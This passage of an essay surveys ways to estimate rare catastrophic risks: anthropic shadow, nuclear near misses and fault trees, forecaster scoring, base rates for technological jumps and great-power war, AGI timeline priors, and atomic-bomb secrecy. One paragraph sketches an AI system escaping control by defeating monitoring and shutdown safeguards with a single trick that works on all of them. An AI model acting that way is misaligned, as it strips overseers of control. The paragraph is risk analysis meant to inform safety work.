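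PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If *P* is 0.5 and *Q* is 0.1, this comes to 0.05/0.55, or 1/11. The eruption had a 50% chance of happening, but survivors will find traces of one only about 9% of the time. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that people who rely on the record will underestimate the danger, here by a factor of 5.5. The factor grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero, so on this view we can learn nothing from a clean record about events that would certainly kill everyone. They call the part of history that nobody could live to observe the "anthropic shadow". For instance, geologists could never find the crater of a 100-kilometre object that hit the Earth in the last million years, however common such objects are.

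The argument applies to hazards that could have destroyed our species or its ancestors and whose frequency we estimate mainly from the Earth's own record. Supervolcanoes and asteroid impacts are examples, although astronomers can partly avoid the problem for impacts by counting asteroids in space.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out part of the evidence. Survivors tend to find fewer eruptions than they should expect given the real risk, but their long survival is also evidence that the risk is low. Thomas argues that these two effects cancel out.

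Suppose people look back over 11 periods and find one eruption, which they survived. They are deciding whether the risk of an eruption is 1/2 per period or 1/11, the frequency they observed. They know that *Q*, the chance of surviving an eruption, is 0.1. Given that they survived all 11 periods, finding exactly one eruption favours the higher risk by about 4 to 1. This is the effect that Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom describe. But the chance of surviving all 11 periods is about 39% with the lower risk and 0.14% with the higher one, so their survival favours the lower risk by about 280 to 1. Combined, the two pieces of evidence favour the lower risk by about 72 to 1.

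The figure of 5.5 is the number of eruptions survivors should expect to find if they already know the risk. Risk analysts instead need to estimate the risk from the number of eruptions that occurred.

Thomas also compares Jack, who lives on Earth, with Jill, who lives on Mars and would exist whatever happened on Earth. Both know the same geological history, and Jill has no reason to adjust her estimate of eruption risk for her own survival. Thomas argues that Jack should reach the same estimate, because he learns nothing more about volcanoes from finding out which of the two he is. Jack's evidence supports that estimate even though he could not have observed a fatal eruption.

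The main remaining dispute is whether ordinary reasoning about chance still works when an event affects how many people will ever exist. Thomas assumes that someone who knows an eruption has a 10% chance of happening should normally be 10% confident that it will. This conflicts with some theories about how people should reason when they don't know who they are in the world, and Thomas expects it to be controversial. It is still more plausible than the alternative, under which even the odds of a coin toss could depend on how many people would be born as a result.

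For nuclear war, the dispute makes little practical difference. Under the original formula, the underestimate can never exceed a factor of 1/*Q*. If people able to study the record had a 90% chance of surviving a nuclear war, the factor would be at most 1.11, which is a much smaller problem than having only a short record of years without nuclear war.

### Near misses as partial data

Catastrophes may be too rare to count, but near misses are more common. Lewis and colleagues list 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002 in which they judge that someone came close to using nuclear weapons. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real first strike would involve far more, so he reported the warning as a false alarm. During the Cuban missile crisis, the captain of a Soviet submarine carrying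 nuclear torpedoes mistook American practice depth charges for an attack and wanted to fire back. A fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded him to wait for orders.

Counting such near misses does not tighten the upper bound on the yearly chance of nuclear war. Thirteen in 41 years is about 0.32 a year. None led to nuclear war, so by the rule of three the upper bound on the chance that any one of them would do so is about 3/13, or 23%. Multiplying the two gives (13/41) × (3/13) = 3/41, or about 7% a year. The thirteens cancel, so we would get the same bound by counting only the years without nuclear war.

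Near misses add information only if there is separate evidence of how close they came to catastrophe. If each of the 13 near misses had a 10% chance of ending in nuclear war, there was a 25% chance that none would. If each had a 1% chance, there was an 88% chance that none would. The absence of nuclear war therefore favours the lower figure by only about 3.5 to 1, so most of the evidence has to come from studying the incidents themselves. Lewis and colleagues conclude that the world has been lucky and that individuals often prevented disaster by disobeying protocol. But they also acknowledge that someone above Petrov might have reached the same conclusion as he did, in which case the incident is partly evidence that the system had more than one safeguard.

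This method also assumes that the list is reasonably complete and that the incidents are comparable. Lewis and colleagues warn that secrecy hides an unknown number of cases, and that relatively open countries, such as Britain and the United States, can look more accident-prone than they are. They had little information on China or North Korea. Four of their incidents come from October and November 1962, so they are not really independent, and two are confrontations between India and Pakistan, whose forces work differently from those of the superpowers. The total also depends on what counts as a near miss. Bennett, in a chapter on using case studies to assess nuclear risks, identifies 12 cases in which leaders used nuclear weapons or may have considered using them, and a separate set of 13 close calls involving accidental or unauthorised detonation.

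### Breaking a catastrophe into steps

Engineers estimate the risk of accidents that have never happened by working out which smaller failures would have to combine to cause them. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes how analysts use this approach in nuclear power and spaceflight, and warns that applying it to nuclear deterrence poses significant challenges. The usual tool is a fault tree, a diagram with the catastrophe at the top and its possible causes below. An AND gate joins conditions that must all hold, so the analyst multiplies the rate of the initial failure by the probability of each further condition. An OR gate joins alternative causes, so the analyst adds their rates.

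Barrett and colleagues built a fault tree for nuclear war caused by a false alarm. In the American system, a report from one type of sensor leads to a Missile Display Conference. If a second type of sensor confirms it, officers hold a Threat Assessment Conference. They call a Missile Attack Conference, at which the president decides whether to launch, only if they have high confidence in the warning. American records for 1977 to 1983 show between 43 and 255 Missile Display Conferences each year. There were two Threat Assessment Conferences in each of three years and none in the other four. The United States is not known to have ever held a Missile Attack Conference, although Russia reached a similar stage in 1995 after mistaking a Norwegian research rocket for a missile.

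The basic calculation starts with six Threat Assessment Conferences in seven years, or about 0.86 a year. If 5% of them reached the president, and a president launched in 2% of those cases (both figures are invented), the launch rate would be 0.86 × 0.05 × 0.02, or about 0.09% a year for one country. The full model also covers crises, when leaders might act on weaker warnings, and terrorist attacks that look like a strike by the other country. Barrett and colleagues gave each uncertain quantity a range of values, and a computer drew 10,000 combinations from those ranges.

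The average estimate was 2% a year and the median 0.9%, with 90% of the results between 0.02% and 7%, a 350-fold range. Assuming that leaders would believe a false alarm only during a crisis lowered the average to 1% and the median to 0.3%. All four figures are below the 8% bound from the 37 quiet years, so the historical record cannot rule any of them out.

The range is wide partly because some steps have almost no data. For a step that has never happened in *n* opportunities, Barrett and colleagues treat every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then update on the *n* cases, which gives an average of 1/(*n* + 2). They knew of only one occasion when a leader had explicitly considered launching in response to a false alarm, and after one such case the formula gives a one-in-three chance of a launch the next time. Nearly all of that figure comes from the starting assumption. Assuming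 fewer false alarms also raises the estimated chance that each one reaches a leader, because there are fewer harmless alarms to update on.

The model also assumes that false alarms happen independently and at a constant rate, that Soviet and Russian systems work much like American ones, and that data from around 1980 still applied three decades later. Barrett and colleagues think some of their inputs are too high but the model leaves out many ways for a war to start, and they advise readers to trust the ranges and trends more than any single estimate. The model is more useful for comparing policies. In the model, the median risk falls from 0.9% to 0.3% a year if both countries credibly keep their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which gives leaders more time to decide.

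An analyst could draw a similar tree for an AI system that escapes its developer's control, with branches for failed monitoring and failed shutdown. The nuclear model had seven years of records from one warning system, but developers replace their AI models much faster than that. It is also harder to defend the assumption that safeguards fail independently. If three safeguards each fail independently one time in ten, all three fail together one time in a thousand. If an AI system is trying to get past them and the same trick works on all three, they could fail together as often as one time in ten. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their model, since terrorists might time an attack for a crisis.

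### Rewarding forecasters for predicting one another

When nobody can check an answer, tournament organisers can still compare the forecasters with each other. In reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues developed, organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records, divide them into separate groups and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. More accurate predictions earn larger prizes. If everyone expects the other group to research the question carefully and without bias, the best way to predict its answer is to do the same.

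That expectation matters because forecasters could also agree on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people estimating deaths from pandemics over the next century. They can all say zero without doing any work, take 100 million from a quick search, or reach 500 million through serious modelling. If the prize depends only on agreement, then once all three give the same answer, none of them gains by switching alone. But if everyone knows that at least one of them will always do the serious modelling, and that it leads everyone who does it to the same answer, the other two have to do it as well to match.

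Forecasters might still shade their answers if they think the other team is biased, or collude with a friend on that team. They might also ignore evidence that they think only they have seen. To address this last problem, Karger and colleagues propose using large teams that share information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%.

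Karger and colleagues tested the method a few weeks in advance on ten questions about conditions on 30 June 2021, such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. The Brier group competed for prizes based on Brier scores, the reciprocal group competed for prizes based on how closely their forecasts matched those of a panel of superforecasters, and the third group had no incentive to be accurate. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the third group. On a second measure, which covered each person's whole range of estimates, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group, at −0.51 against −0.61.

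This is good evidence that asking people to predict a skilled panel's forecasts makes them try about as hard as asking them to predict events, but it doesn't show that the panel is right about questions nobody can check. Superforecasters' record on oil prices a few weeks ahead justifies using their forecasts as a stand-in for the truth, but they have no such record on human extinction. Suppose both groups will say that the risk from AI is 1%, and one member has good reason to think it is 10%. If she can't persuade the others, she will still score best by answering 1%. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose such methods in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores, which is a sensible limit on their use.

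*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a prediction market in which people forecast one after another, each seeing all the earlier forecasts. After every forecast, the market has a fixed chance of closing. It then pays most participants according to how much closer they moved the forecast to the final one, and pays the last few a flat fee. The market uses the final forecast in place of the true answer because the last forecaster has seen the most information. The paper proves that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest, provided that all participants are rational, start from the same beliefs and have private information that is independent once the true answer is fixed. People who forecast AI catastrophe rarely meet these conditions, because they start from very different beliefs and get much of their information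 from the same few essays and scenarios.

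## Counting precedents to get a base rate

Wars between great powers and sudden leaps in technology are uncommon, but history contains enough of both to count. In reference-class forecasting, a forecaster works out what share of past situations like the present one led to a war or a leap, and starts from that figure. The standard example comes from *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), in which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-author Dan Lovallo describe a team that Kahneman joined in Israel to write a school course on decision-making.

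The team's members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked their expert on curriculum design how other teams had done on the same kind of task. He recalled that about 40% had given up, and he couldn't think of any others that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. He also rated this team slightly below average. It finished eight years later.

The expert had done most of the method in his head. He chose a class of cases, teams writing a new course from scratch, and recalled how they ended. A researcher should write down the rule for inclusion before looking up any outcomes, and make it precise enough that a colleague working alone would produce the same list. The rule should make clear, for example, whether a team that rewrote half of an old course belongs. The researcher must also decide what counts as the outcome and how long to wait for it, because a team still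 at work in its sixth year has neither finished nor given up.

Some cases will be missing from the count, and they are rarely missing at random. Suppose a historian finds 20 past attempts to slow down a dangerous technology, of which 10 worked. If every success left a record but only half of the failures did, there were 20 failures, and the success rate is 10 in 30, not 10 in 20. Nobody will know the exact share of lost failures, so it makes sense to calculate the rate with several values.

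The last step is to adjust for how the new case differs. Suppose public support was twice as common among the successes as among the failures, and the new attempt has it. A base rate of one in three, or odds of 1 to 2, then becomes even odds. This adjustment is valid only if the researcher didn't already use public support to choose the class, since that would count it twice.

With few cases, the raw share of successes can be an unreasonable estimate. After three failures in three attempts, it would give the fourth no chance of success. Laplace's rule of succession avoids this by putting the probability that an event will happen in the next trial at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *s* is the number of times it happened in *n* trials. Three straight failures therefore give 1/5. Barrett and colleagues used this formula with *s* = 0 for the untested steps in their model of nuclear war.

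### Sudden jumps in technological progress

Bostrom's argument for a decisive lead depends on AI improving abruptly. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) counted abrupt improvements in other technologies to estimate how unusual that would be.

AI Impacts began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced suddenly, according to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. Some came from a cash bounty, others from questions on Facebook and Quora or from image searches for steep graphs. The researchers set many suggestions aside for lack of data and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, such as bridge spans, particle accelerators and chess programs.

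Each jump was measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new machine that reaches 800 has added 200 units, or 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five of those years have already passed, so the jump is 95 years.

The researchers found 88 jumps of ten years or more, 39 of which were a century or more. Many of these came from noisy or patchy records, where almost any new point would look surprising, so a researcher judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning a clear break from an established trend. Fourteen of the jumps of a century or more were judged robust. They occurred in 12 of the 38 trends, and ten events caused all fourteen.

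The atomic bomb was one of them. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half to twice the power of TNT per unit weight. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the power of TNT, a jump equal to some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

The size of a jump depends heavily on the curve fitted to the earlier points. The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. It was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, and the hyperbola fits the growth of British warships better.

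Twelve trends in 38 is 32%, which AI Impacts treats as a loose upper bound on the share of technologies that jump, because its researchers went looking for jumps. To get a fairer sample, *A prior for technological discontinuities* (Sempere, 2020) took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably hadn't been thinking about jumps. Working mostly from the Wikipedia article on each one, Sempere judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. Twelve of the jumps were big, or 24%. Sempere then assumed that a third of the big ones would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests, which leaves 4 in 50. The method is cruder than AI Impacts', but the sample is better, and I expect most of the error to come from one person's judgement of what counts as big.

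An AI Impacts researcher replied in the comments that the group had already studied eight of the fifty and found large, robust jumps in three. Sempere had marked seven of those eight as probable big jumps, so the overlap gives some support to the guess of one third.

These percentages are all chances that a technology jumps at some point in its history, but planning for the next twenty years requires an annual rate. AI Impacts' average is about 0.1% a year per trend, or 2% over twenty years. Sempere, relying on a good deal of intuition, gave AI a 30% chance of jumping at all and perhaps a 2% chance each year if it does, which together come to 10% over twenty years. The chance of a jump also rises with the number of measures that count. If ten independent measures of AI ability matter strategically and each has a 0.1% chance of jumping each year, the chance that at least one jumps within twenty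 years is 18%.

Jumps were also more common in trends that tracked features of products, such as the size of ships. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Neither of the two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, had any. AI Impacts wrote in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) that it knew of no compelling argument for thinking a large jump was more likely in AI than the low base rate for all technologies suggests, though it called the question open.

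That is a fair conclusion about jumps as AI Impacts defined them, but strategists worry about falling behind a rival, which can happen without such a jump. One commenter on Sempere's essay, arguing that large jumps in AI are unlikely, imagined a secret American project that spent about $1 trillion on AI when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. At the rate AI computing was then growing, this would have been a jump of slightly under four years, too small for AI Impacts to record. A government four years behind would still have reason to worry. Another commenter raised the same problem by asking whether progress in large ships had looked continuous to the Aztecs.

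The study is more useful for explaining how jumps happen. Aeroplanes improved steadily from 1903, but none could cross the Atlantic nonstop until 1919. The first that could was about four times as fast as the fastest liner, so gradual progress in flight sped up ocean crossings by as much as more than a century of progress at the earlier rate would have. Grace points out that anyone watching rockets get faster could have predicted a similar jump from intercontinental missiles. AI could follow the same pattern if systems improve smoothly but become useful without supervision only above some level of reliability.

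### Rising powers and war

Many scenarios about AI include a race between the United States and China that could end in war. The best-known base rate for such a war comes from the political scientist Graham Allison, who popularised the term "Thucydides's Trap" for the danger when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, which Allison's project at Harvard compiled, contains 16 such rivalries over five hundred years. Twelve of them (75%) ended in war. Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 13/18, or 72%, that the next such rivalry will end in war.

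According to the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*, the research team looked for every case since 1500 in which a rising power threatened to displace a major ruling power. It made an exception to the start date for Portugal and Spain, who settled their rivalry by treaty in 1494. The team followed leading historians in deciding which cases qualified, and counted a conflict as war if it killed at least 1,000 people a year. It argued that the usual worries about selection bias did not apply because it had tried to include every case instead of a sample.

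Critics have objected to the list for several reasons. Hanania (2021), in *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, looked at 14 further cases that the project was considering, only seven of which had ended in war.

| Cases | Wars | Share | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allison's original 16 | 12 | 75% | 72% |
| With the 14 further cases | 19 of 30 | 63% | 63% |
| Only those since about 1950 | 1 of 7 | 14% | 22% |

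If war and peace were equally likely, 12 or more wars in 16 independent cases would happen by chance about 4% of the time, and 19 or more in 30 about 10% of the time. Hanania argues only that, without clearer definitions, nobody can tell whether the extra cases belong on the list. For example, the project counts Germany's rise within Europe since the 1990s as a peaceful transition, although Germany, Britain and France were allies, but it leaves out the American takeover of France's role in Indochina. A replication team at New York University also found that the project had never formally defined "rising power" or "ruling power".

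Rosemary Foot, in Jackson's set of reviews *Is War with China Coming?*, asked why Allison's list omitted Japan, whose economic rise alarmed Americans in the 1980s but did not lead to war. Jack Levy, in *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020), objected that Allison treats the First World War as a struggle between Britain and Germany, when the rising power Germany feared most was Russia. With Levy's correction, the war would still count as a case, but its lesson would change because Germany would be the established power that feared being overtaken.

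Hanania's most serious objection is that Allison's selection rule admits only countries that already threaten each other. Hanania compares this to finding the most aggressive people in a bar, counting how often they fight, and drawing conclusions about any two people with strong arms. The team's defence that it included every case does not answer the objection, because the rule determines which cases count. The objection has less force for someone who thinks the United States and China are already antagonists, since antagonists are then the right comparison. But the count still cannot show that economic growth alone leads two countries toward war.

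The sixteen cases are also less independent than they look. The Hapsburgs appear in three of the first four, and France, one of their rivals, asked the Ottoman Empire, another rival, for help. Some rivalries lasted so long that war at some point was almost unavoidable. The file treats the Ottoman-Hapsburg wars, which ran from 1526 to 1699, as a single case. A 75% chance of war spread evenly over a century is about 13% per decade, which is much less alarming for anyone planning ten years ahead.

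Allison has replied to the statistical criticism by saying that the project explores a phenomenon and was never a data set for statisticians. But he also wrote in *The Atlantic* that "judging by the historical record, war is more likely than not". Hanania is right that the two statements don't fit together, because a writer who draws a probability from a count has to accept questions about the count.

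The leaders in the newest case know about the old ones. Xi Jinping asked Donald Trump in Beijing on 14 May 2026 whether their countries could overcome the Thucydides Trap, according to CNA's *Xi's 'Thucydides' Trap' warning during summit with Trump revives debate*. In Washington that September, Xi said that they could (Wang 2026, *How US and China can nimbly escape the Thucydides Trap*). The political scientist Steve Chan, whose book Levy reviewed, fears that talk of dangerous transitions could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. It could also make leaders more careful. Either effect would make the present rivalry differ from one between sixteenth-century kings, who did not know the statistic.

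### Estimating the arrival of AGI from past failures

There are no past arrivals of AGI to count, but a forecaster can count the years in which it failed to arrive. Davidson (2021) did this in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. The introduction, posted separately as *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. It dates the field of AI to a 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains the model as a series of trials that each succeed or fail.

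If each year counts as a trial, there had been 64 failures since 1956 by the end of 2020, so Laplace's rule gives a 1/66, or 1.5%, chance of success in 2021. After *n* failures, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). For the 16 years to the end of 2036, that is 16/81, or 20%.

The trouble is what the same rule would have implied in 1956. With no failures yet, it gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance within ten, which nobody should have believed after looking at the computers of the time. Davidson's remedy was to choose the first year's probability by considering how often other ambitious research succeeds. If that probability is *p*, the chance of success in the next *m* trials becomes

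*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1/*p* − 1)

which is Laplace's rule again when *p* is 1/2. Davidson's central value was about 1/300, which lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 4.2%. A value of 1/100 gives 8.9%, and 1/1,000 gives 1.5%.

The failures favour the lower starting probability. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of 64 failures in a row was 1/65, or 1.5%. Under Davidson's version, with a first-year probability of 1/300, it was 82%. Someone who gave the two versions equal weight in 1956 should have favoured Davidson's by about 54 to 1 by the end of 2020.

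It also makes the answer much less sensitive to the starting date:

| First year of the count | Failures by the end of 2020 | Chance by 2036, Laplace's rule | Chance by 2036, *p* = 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1642, Pascal's calculating machine | 378 | 4% | 2.3% |
| 1956, Dartmouth meeting | 64 | 20% | 4.2% |
| 2012, the image-recognition system AlexNet | 8 | 64% | 5.0% |

Changing the trial from a year to a month barely affects the result of Laplace's rule, since 192/961 is also 20%. The choice of unit matters more when trials don't accumulate at a steady rate over time. Davidson also tried counting researcher-years and the computing power used to develop AI. As an invented example, suppose the computing power used in the largest AI project had doubled 50 times by the end of 2020 and would double another 25 times by 2036. If each doubling is a trial, Laplace's rule gives 25/76, or 33%. If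 money ran short and there were only 10 more doublings, it would give 10/61, or 16%.

After considering these versions, Davidson settled on a central estimate of about 8% by 2036, with other plausible choices giving 1% to 18%. The table shows that the date of the first trial hardly matters once *p* is small, so a commenter on the *Grokking* explanation was too harsh in calling the approach useless because no clear event counts as a "first trial" of building AGI. But the answer then depends mostly on *p*, and choosing *p* means deciding which other research projects AGI resembles.

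No system meets Davidson's definition as of December 2026. This is weak evidence about whether the estimate was good, since the version with *p* = 1/300 gave only a 1.6% chance of AGI in those six years, and even Laplace's rule gave only 8.5%. Adding six more failures lowers the first version's chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 2.6%. Meanwhile AI has improved a great deal, and forecasters such as Kokotajlo expect superintelligence within a few years. Counting failures gives a year of stagnation the same weight as a year of rapid progress. Davidson offered the figure as a prior to update with evidence about how the research was going, and by 2026 that evidence deserves far more weight than the count.

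### The dispute over the outside view

Kahneman and Lovallo called a forecast based on other teams' results the outside view, and one based on the details of one's own project the inside view. They favoured the outside view because the details tend to mislead people in the same direction. The curriculum team could picture the chapters they had left to write, but not the many ways they might be delayed. Their expert already knew how other teams had fared, but still gave an optimistic estimate before someone asked about those teams.

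The economist Robin Hanson applied the idea to AI in essays from 2008. He grouped the arrival of machine intelligence with the beginnings of farming and industry, each of which made the world economy grow many times faster. Another change of that size might make the economy double in weeks or months instead of about every fifteen years. Two precedents are very few, but Hanson argued that they are better than none, and that a theory of how AI will unfold has no track record.

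Eliezer Yudkowsky, who debated Hanson that year, has argued that the outside view works when the new case comes from the same population as the old ones, as one more curriculum project does, and fails when different causes are at work. Each side can then keep proposing reference classes, comparing AI to electricity, the evolution of human intelligence, or nuclear weapons. People in the field call this reference class tennis. The length of the dispute is a fair guide to how much weight the base rate deserves. It deserves real weight if informed people accept the class with little argument, but a disputed class is closer to an analogy, even if it yields a percentage.

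In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI Impacts' study of jumps, objected that people had begun to use "outside view" for much more than reference-class forecasting. It could mean extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several models, or distrusting a conclusion because it sounds weird. Evidence that counting similar cases improves forecasts does not show that any of these other habits does. Someone who dismisses AI risk by appealing to "the outside view" may therefore be relying on the track record of a method they haven't used. Kokotajlo proposed that people stop saying "outside view" and "inside view" and name the method they are using.

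One defense of the loose uses of "outside view" is that they all prompt forecasters to ask how often arguments that feel convincing have turned out to be right. People who think about AI all day may need that reminder more than most, but more specific wording gives it better. A critic can check the claim that most past forecasts of imminent AGI were wrong, but can do very little with advice to take the outside view.

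Another reply is that better vocabulary doesn't settle how much weight a count should get against a detailed model of the case, which is what Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about. Kokotajlo's proposal can't settle that, but it makes the disagreement easier to locate. A forecaster can give the result for each plausible class, its weight, and the reason for that weight. With equal weights on the three starting dates in the table, Laplace's rule gives AGI a 29% chance by 2036. A reader who thinks 2012 is an absurd starting date can drop it and get 12%.

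## Studying one case in depth: the atomic bomb

A researcher can study one case in depth and trace its causes step by step, instead of learning a little about many cases to count precedents. Writers on AI strategy often choose the invention of the atomic bomb and the attempts to control it, from about 1938 to 1951. This history is relevant to three claims about AI: that scientists can restrain a dangerous technology by keeping it secret, that a leading project can keep its lead long enough to leave safety work to the end, and that rivals can agree to international control.

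### Szilárd's campaign for secrecy

In a nuclear chain reaction, each nucleus that splits releases neutrons that split others. The Hungarian physicist Leó Szilárd thought of this in London in 1933, five years before anyone knew that uranium nuclei could split, and realised that it might make a bomb possible. He patented the idea in 1934 to keep it secret. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Grace asked the historian whether a patent doesn't usually make something more public. The British navy did keep the patent itself secret. But according to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Grace's 72-page study of Szilárd, the patent neither kept nuclear technology secret nor drew the military's attention to it.

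Szilárd's main campaign began in January 1939, when news reached New York that chemists in Germany had split uranium. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs the campaign from the physicists' papers and from interviews. Szilárd asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilárd wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris, that a cable would follow if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later and didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons, which a chain reaction needs.

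By the end of March, Germany had invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, and Szilárd's friends cabled Paris with a proper plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, and so did a group in Washington. Joliot's team refused because they doubted that everyone would keep to a pact proposed by two refugees, they needed published discoveries to raise money, and they had read a mistaken news report that Americans had already published their main result. On 22 April they published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

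A second attempt to keep fission research secret worked. In 1940 a senior colleague at Columbia asked Fermi to withhold the finding that carbon would work well in a reactor, and Fermi reluctantly agreed. Szilárd persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper that described, in effect, how to make plutonium for a bomb. In June, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on the subject, without government help.

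MIRI reports that Grace thought Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German bomb project, but that this may have mattered little because Germany fell far behind for other reasons. Weart gives secrecy more credit. German scientists measured carbon wrongly and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Fermi's figures might have corrected their error. But Ord points out in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that Soviet physicists published accurate figures in 1940. The Germans do not seem to have noticed. Germany also worked out the route to plutonium in July 1940, about two months after Turner agreed to wait.

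The Soviet Union may be a better example of secrecy working, because its scientists learned of plutonium's value only in 1943, from spies. But in 1940 Soviet scientists noticed that famous names were vanishing from American journals, and guessed that the United States was working on a bomb. The episode shows that scientists can censor themselves, but it is much weaker evidence that self-censorship slows a rival.

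A report by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis, reviewed by Langosco (2022) in *Linkpost*, argues that the scientists had little influence over anything important. The strong form of their thesis is that only the people who make decisions can reliably affect them. Langosco accepts a weaker version, that anyone who wants influence needs a good understanding of the institutions involved.

Szilárd and Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about atomic bombs supports Burja and Lerangis. The letter led to a government committee on uranium, but according to MIRI, the committee does not appear to have caused the American programme's later acceleration. Its chairman filed away a crucial British report, and American scientists learned of the findings only after a physicist flew over from Britain to ask what had happened to it. The programme spent only $15 million in its first three years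 and more than a hundred times as much in the next three. A historian who knew only about the letter and the bomb might have assumed that the letter caused the bomb.

In 1940, though, the scientists made the decisions themselves. They wrote the papers and ran the journals, and one editor handled nearly all important American physics papers. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and Germany was overrunning France. Even so, one unwilling team had ruined the plan a year earlier. If ten AI companies each had an independent 90% chance of keeping a discovery secret, the chance that all ten would do so is only 35%.

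### Keeping a lead long enough to make the technology safe

Secrecy could also help one project stay ahead of the others. One suggestion for AI is that a project should first make its systems more powerful and leave work on safety and control until just before they reach general intelligence. Ord thinks the history of Soviet spying counts against this suggestion.

The United States had a working bomb six and a half years after the discovery of fission. The Manhattan Project, which covered the last three of those years, employed about 125,000 people at its peak. The Soviet Union was an American ally at the time and had recruited spies in both Britain and the United States. In September 1941, a British official sent it a summary of British atomic research, at about the same time as American scientists saw the results. It learned in March 1943 that reactors could produce plutonium for a bomb.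 In October 1945, it received a very detailed account of the plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. By one Soviet estimate, the spies supplied 10,000 typewritten pages. Historians often estimate that they saved the Soviet programme one to two years.

Ord infers from this that an AI project's key ideas would reach its rivals between two months and two years after each breakthrough, even with security as tight as at Los Alamos. The rivals would be just behind, so the leader would have almost no time for safety work at the end. Ord concludes that researchers need to do the safety work alongside the rest of the project.

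The dates at which countries acquired each weapon suggest that the first part of this inference is too strong:

| | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 1952 | 1960 | 1964 |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 1957 | 1968 | 1967 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1960 | 1968 | 1985 | 1971 |

Ideas may have leaked within two years, but factories are harder to steal, and the first Soviet bomb came four years after the American one. About two-thirds of American spending went on building plants, and about 60% of the budget went on enriching uranium. In 1945, a project that needed six months at the end for safety work could have taken them without losing its lead. The lead was shorter with missiles and with the fusion bomb, although the Soviet test of 1953 got most of its power from fission, and a true fusion bomb followed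 in 1955.

How long an AI project's lead lasts also depends on what the lead consists of. If it is a huge stock of specialised chips, a rival who steals the project's ideas still has to get the chips. But if it is a trained model, a thief can copy its weights, the numbers that training produces, and skip the training. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, note that nuclear history has no direct parallel to this. The Soviet Union stole the design of a plutonium bomb but still had to make the plutonium.

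A leader who plans to use the lead to work on safety must also know how long it will last. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) shows that American officials disagreed sharply about this. In September 1944, two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought that the Soviet Union lacked the industry, scientists and uranium to do so. The Soviet test in August 1949 surprised most American intelligence and military planners.

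The Manhattan Project did one important piece of safety work three years before the first test. In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller noticed that a bomb might get hot enough to start a reaction in the air or the oceans that would spread around the world. The scientists immediately did further calculations and concluded that this could not happen. Ord gives them credit for checking, but regrets that secrecy ruled out external review and that they had strong reasons to want a reassuring answer.

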